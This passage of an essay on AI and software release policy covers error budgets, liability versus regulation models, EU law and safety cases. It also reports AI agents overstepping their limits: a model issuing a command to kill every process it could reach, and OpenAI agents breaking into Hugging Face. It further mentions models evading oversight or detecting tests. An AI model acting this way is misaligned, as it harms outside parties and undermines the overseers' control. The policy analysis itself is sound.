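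It also has to define an error. When OpenAI restored access to its long-running model in 2026, it judged that the unwanted actions its new safeguards had missed were minor. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. People can reasonably disagree about whether a near miss like that should count, and that question is easier to settle before anyone is waiting for the model.

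Even with a good rule, staged release delays fixes for most users and gives little protection when a single user could cause all the harm.

Google uses a stopping rule called an error budget for services that are already running. Under the policy in *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a team sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the remaining 0.1% is its budget. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks may therefore fail up to 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back on target. The team halts changes because they cause about 70% of outages.

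A team can also count its error budget in minutes. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of outage in 30 days (43,200 minutes). If each faulty release takes the payroll service down for 15 minutes, the budget allows two in 30 days. If the engineers learn to reverse a release in five minutes, it allows eight. The extra faulty releases may therefore cancel the whole benefit of quicker repair, an offset of 100%, but the company stops new releases once customers have lost 43 minutes. Wilde thought that drivers have a target level of risk, and an error budget deliberately sets one for a team.

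Failures unrelated to new releases use some of the budget. In Google Cloud's worked scenarios, ordinary background errors use half of it, which would leave the payroll company about 22 minutes.

A single bad day can use up a whole month's budget, and the strict rule would block releases for a month. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that this may be unacceptable in practice and suggests that the team at least release much less often while it fixes the causes. At $50,000 for each week of delay, a 30-day halt would cost the payroll company over $200,000, which gives it a good reason to listen to its testers. But the company sets this rule itself and can waive it. In Thurgood's policy, disputes about the budget go to the chief technology officer, who may also want the next release.

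An error budget also covers only the failures that a service records. A payslip with the wrong overtime looks like a successful request, and a leak of every employee's salary might not use any of the budget. An AI assistant could confidently give wrong answers for years without exceeding its error budget.

### Lawsuits and required testing

If other people bear the harm, a company's rules may reflect only its own interests. A court can make the company pay afterwards, or a regulator can require a minimum of care beforehand. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) asks when each works better.

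In his model, spending *x* on care lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

A company that may have to pay damages minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that the victims sue and *y* is what the company owns. It takes too little care if victims sometimes don't sue or if the harm exceeds its assets. A regulator doesn't have to worry about either problem. But it can't see how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

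In the release-timing model, suppose two companies each start with 100 defects and pay $50,000 for a week of testing and delay. One sells shift-scheduling software, in which each defect left at release does $10,000 of harm. The other sells payroll software, in which each does $90,000. All the harm falls on other people, and the regulator knows only that the average harm per defect is $50,000.

| Rule | Shift program | Wage program | Total cost |
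|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal testing times | 6.9 weeks | 28.9 weeks | $2.79m |
| Damages for half the harm | 0 weeks | 22.0 weeks | $3.10m |
| 23 weeks required of both | 23.0 weeks | 23.0 weeks | $3.30m |
| 6.9 weeks required, plus damages for half the harm | 6.9 weeks | 22.0 weeks | $2.95m |
| Damages for a tenth of the harm | 0 weeks | 5.9 weeks | $6.29m |

Damages for half the harm work better than the uniform standard because each company knows its own program. Combining the two works better still, which is Shavell's main result. The regulator can set a low standard that makes the safer company do some testing, and rely on lawsuits to make the more dangerous one do more. But if victims recover only a tenth of the harm, the regulator should require 23 weeks of testing from both companies, and lawsuits then add nothing.

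Much of the harm from AI models may be closer to the bottom row. Someone who loses a job after an employer's chatbot misjudges her may never learn that a model was involved, and small harms spread over millions of people rarely lead to lawsuits. Irreversible harm can exceed everything the company owns, leaving it unable to pay full damages. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which also considers administrative costs, concludes that regulators should directly control activities with serious hazards to health or the environment.

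Required testing can also help a company that misjudges its risk. In an extension of Shavell's model, the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't, and can correct them when they underestimate it. An AI developer usually knows more about its model than any regulator, but a regulator that received incident reports from every developer might notice a pattern that no single company could see.

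### Approval, withdrawal and their costs

A regulator can also decide whether a company may sell a product, and later order the company to withdraw it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares these powers with liability. In its model, the company pays for tests before release, and more evidence arrives while people use the product. Ideally, the company would test the product until the evidence was good enough to release it or bad enough to abandon it, and would withdraw a released product if later evidence turned out badly. Without regulation, it would release the product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether or not the product is harmful.

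Making a company pay for all the harm its product causes works perfectly if the company also receives all the product's benefits. But if much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability discourages the company from testing potentially valuable products and leads it to withdraw them too soon. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend combining liability with standards for approval and withdrawal when the benefit to others is small. When it is large, they recommend lenient standards and no liability.

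They think this roughly matches practice. Ordinary products need little approval but carry a lot of liability, while medicines go through long trials but face few lawsuits. A new drug takes about 12 years from first laboratory tests to American approval, whereas testing the Boeing 737 MAX airliner took less than two. Two of those aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people whom no later software change could help.

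The threat of a forced withdrawal can also make a company test for longer. A company that pays damages stops selling a harmful product when the product is no longer profitable, so it loses little by stopping. A regulator may force the company to stop while the product is still making money. In the model, if testing is cheap, the company responds by testing for longer before release to delay the possible loss of those profits.

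These findings depend on the assumptions that everyone can see the test results and that withdrawing a product ends the harm. Drug companies have to publish their trial results, but software buyers can't see how a program did in testing. And no regulator can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Even a regulator that acts sensibly after release may discourage companies from looking for harm before it. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies products that their makers can't easily modify. A company that spends resources on investigating harm is less likely to finish the product. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a company gains nothing by discovering harm and is fined if it does. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown and imposes the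 largest possible fine when the harm is known, so the company makes no profit either way.

Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a regulator may have to accept some worse decisions after release to give companies a reason to investigate. For instance, it could limit fines for very dangerous products so that a company that revealed the harm could still profit. This would be hard to defend in public after an accident.

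Long approval has a more obvious drawback, since it delays useful products and can also delay fixes. In the payroll example with cheap fixes, each residual defect cost $10,000, including $2,000 of harm a week. If a regulator took another four weeks to approve each fix, that would rise to $18,000. The company would look more careful because it would test for 12.8 weeks instead of 6.9, but the total cost would rise from $0.85 million to $1.14 million. A regulator can avoid delaying urgent fixes by letting companies release them first and reviewing them afterwards, much as Google's policy exempts security fixes from a halt. But a company might present a new feature as a fix, and a faulty urgent update can do a lot of damage, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage.

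### European law in December 2026

The European Union now has binding rules on several of these points, although some of them don't apply yet.

| Law | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | Report attacks and serious security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other rules | Secure design, testing and free security updates | 11 December 2027 |
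| Product Liability Directive | Compensate people harmed by defective products, including software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Test the most capable models and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers of software and connected devices to assess security risks, choose secure default settings and sell products without any known flaw that attackers could exploit. After the sale, they must fix flaws without delay and free of charge for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Where appropriate, products must install updates automatically unless the user opts out.

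Makers also have to issue security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. The organisations in the study of Apache web servers were slower to install updates with many new features, so this rule should help fixes reach users sooner.

A maker that learns of an attack on a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours and send a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. These reporting duties also apply to products already on the market. Most of the other duties will cover older products only if the maker substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. Breaking the main rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

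The Act covers a payroll program that customers install and any of the maker's servers that the program needs. It probably doesn't cover a payroll service or chatbot that people use only through a website, though a separate law governs the security of many cloud providers.

Banning the sale of products with known flaws could reward companies for testing less, because they will then know of fewer flaws. The duties to assess risks and test regularly are meant to prevent this, but the authorities will have to judge whether the testing was serious.

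A duty to patch may also encourage early release. Suppose each defect left at release costs the payroll company $10,000 and its customers $40,000, so the company tests for 6.9 weeks and leaves 50 defects. The law then requires it to keep a permanent repair team. Since it has to pay the team anyway, each additional defect now costs it only $2,000, and in the model it stops testing. Its customers get 100 defects instead of 50, so they gain only if faster repairs cut the harm from each defect by more than half. A duty to patch therefore works best together with duties that apply before release, which the Act also contains.

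The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for harm caused by defects. The maker can't use a licence to exclude this liability. It usually isn't liable for a defect that arose after sale, unless the cause was a missing security update that it could have supplied. Releasing a patch doesn't cancel liability for earlier harm. But the directive covers only individuals' losses from injury, damaged property and lost data, so an employee whose only loss was a week's overtime couldn't claim. Courts can make a complicated case easier to prove, but the victim must first suspect that the software caused the harm.

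The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to test how the models behave under attack, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. It doesn't set a minimum testing period. The figure of 20 working days comes from the code of practice, which companies can voluntarily sign and use to show that they comply. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, but a developer could meet it by running weak tests for a month.

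OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with the AI Act's code and with a Californian law on the most advanced models. It covers released models and, in some cases, models used only internally, where they might evade the company's oversight. Covering internal models matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any release.

### Safety cases and evaluators inside the company

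A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop as well as to release. It counts training as part of development, so under its proposal a company that had paused training, as OpenAI did in August 2026, would have to justify starting again.

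Suppose the payroll company has to argue, in a safety case, that its assistant won't tell one employee what another earns. It might cite its tests, a filter that checks each answer, and its ability to switch the assistant off within an hour. A reviewer could ask how long the company would take to notice a leak, and what it would do about salaries that people had already seen. If the company said it would notice within a day, anyone could later compare that forecast with what happened. A safety case is particularly useful when a company might misjudge how well it can repair problems, because the company has to write down what it expects repair to achieve.

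The main objection to safety cases is that the developer usually writes them and chooses the evidence. A well-organised case can still omit the danger that matters, and tests may mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. A regulator that had to approve safety cases would need experts who could find the gaps, and most of those experts work for developers.

Outside evaluators who work inside the company could check more of the evidence themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. These evaluators could see incidents during training and everyday internal use, which testers with a few days' access before release can't. They might also notice when a company restarts a test after a superficial repair, as OpenAI did four days before its agents broke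 into Hugging Face.

But a company can withdraw promises like these, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause training. The evaluators would also depend on the company for access, as outside testers do today. They would be more independent if the company couldn't remove them for an unwelcome finding and they could publish their conclusions without its approval. Even then, they could only warn, unless a contract or law gave them the power to stop a release. If they had that power, somebody would have to decide what happened when they were wrong.
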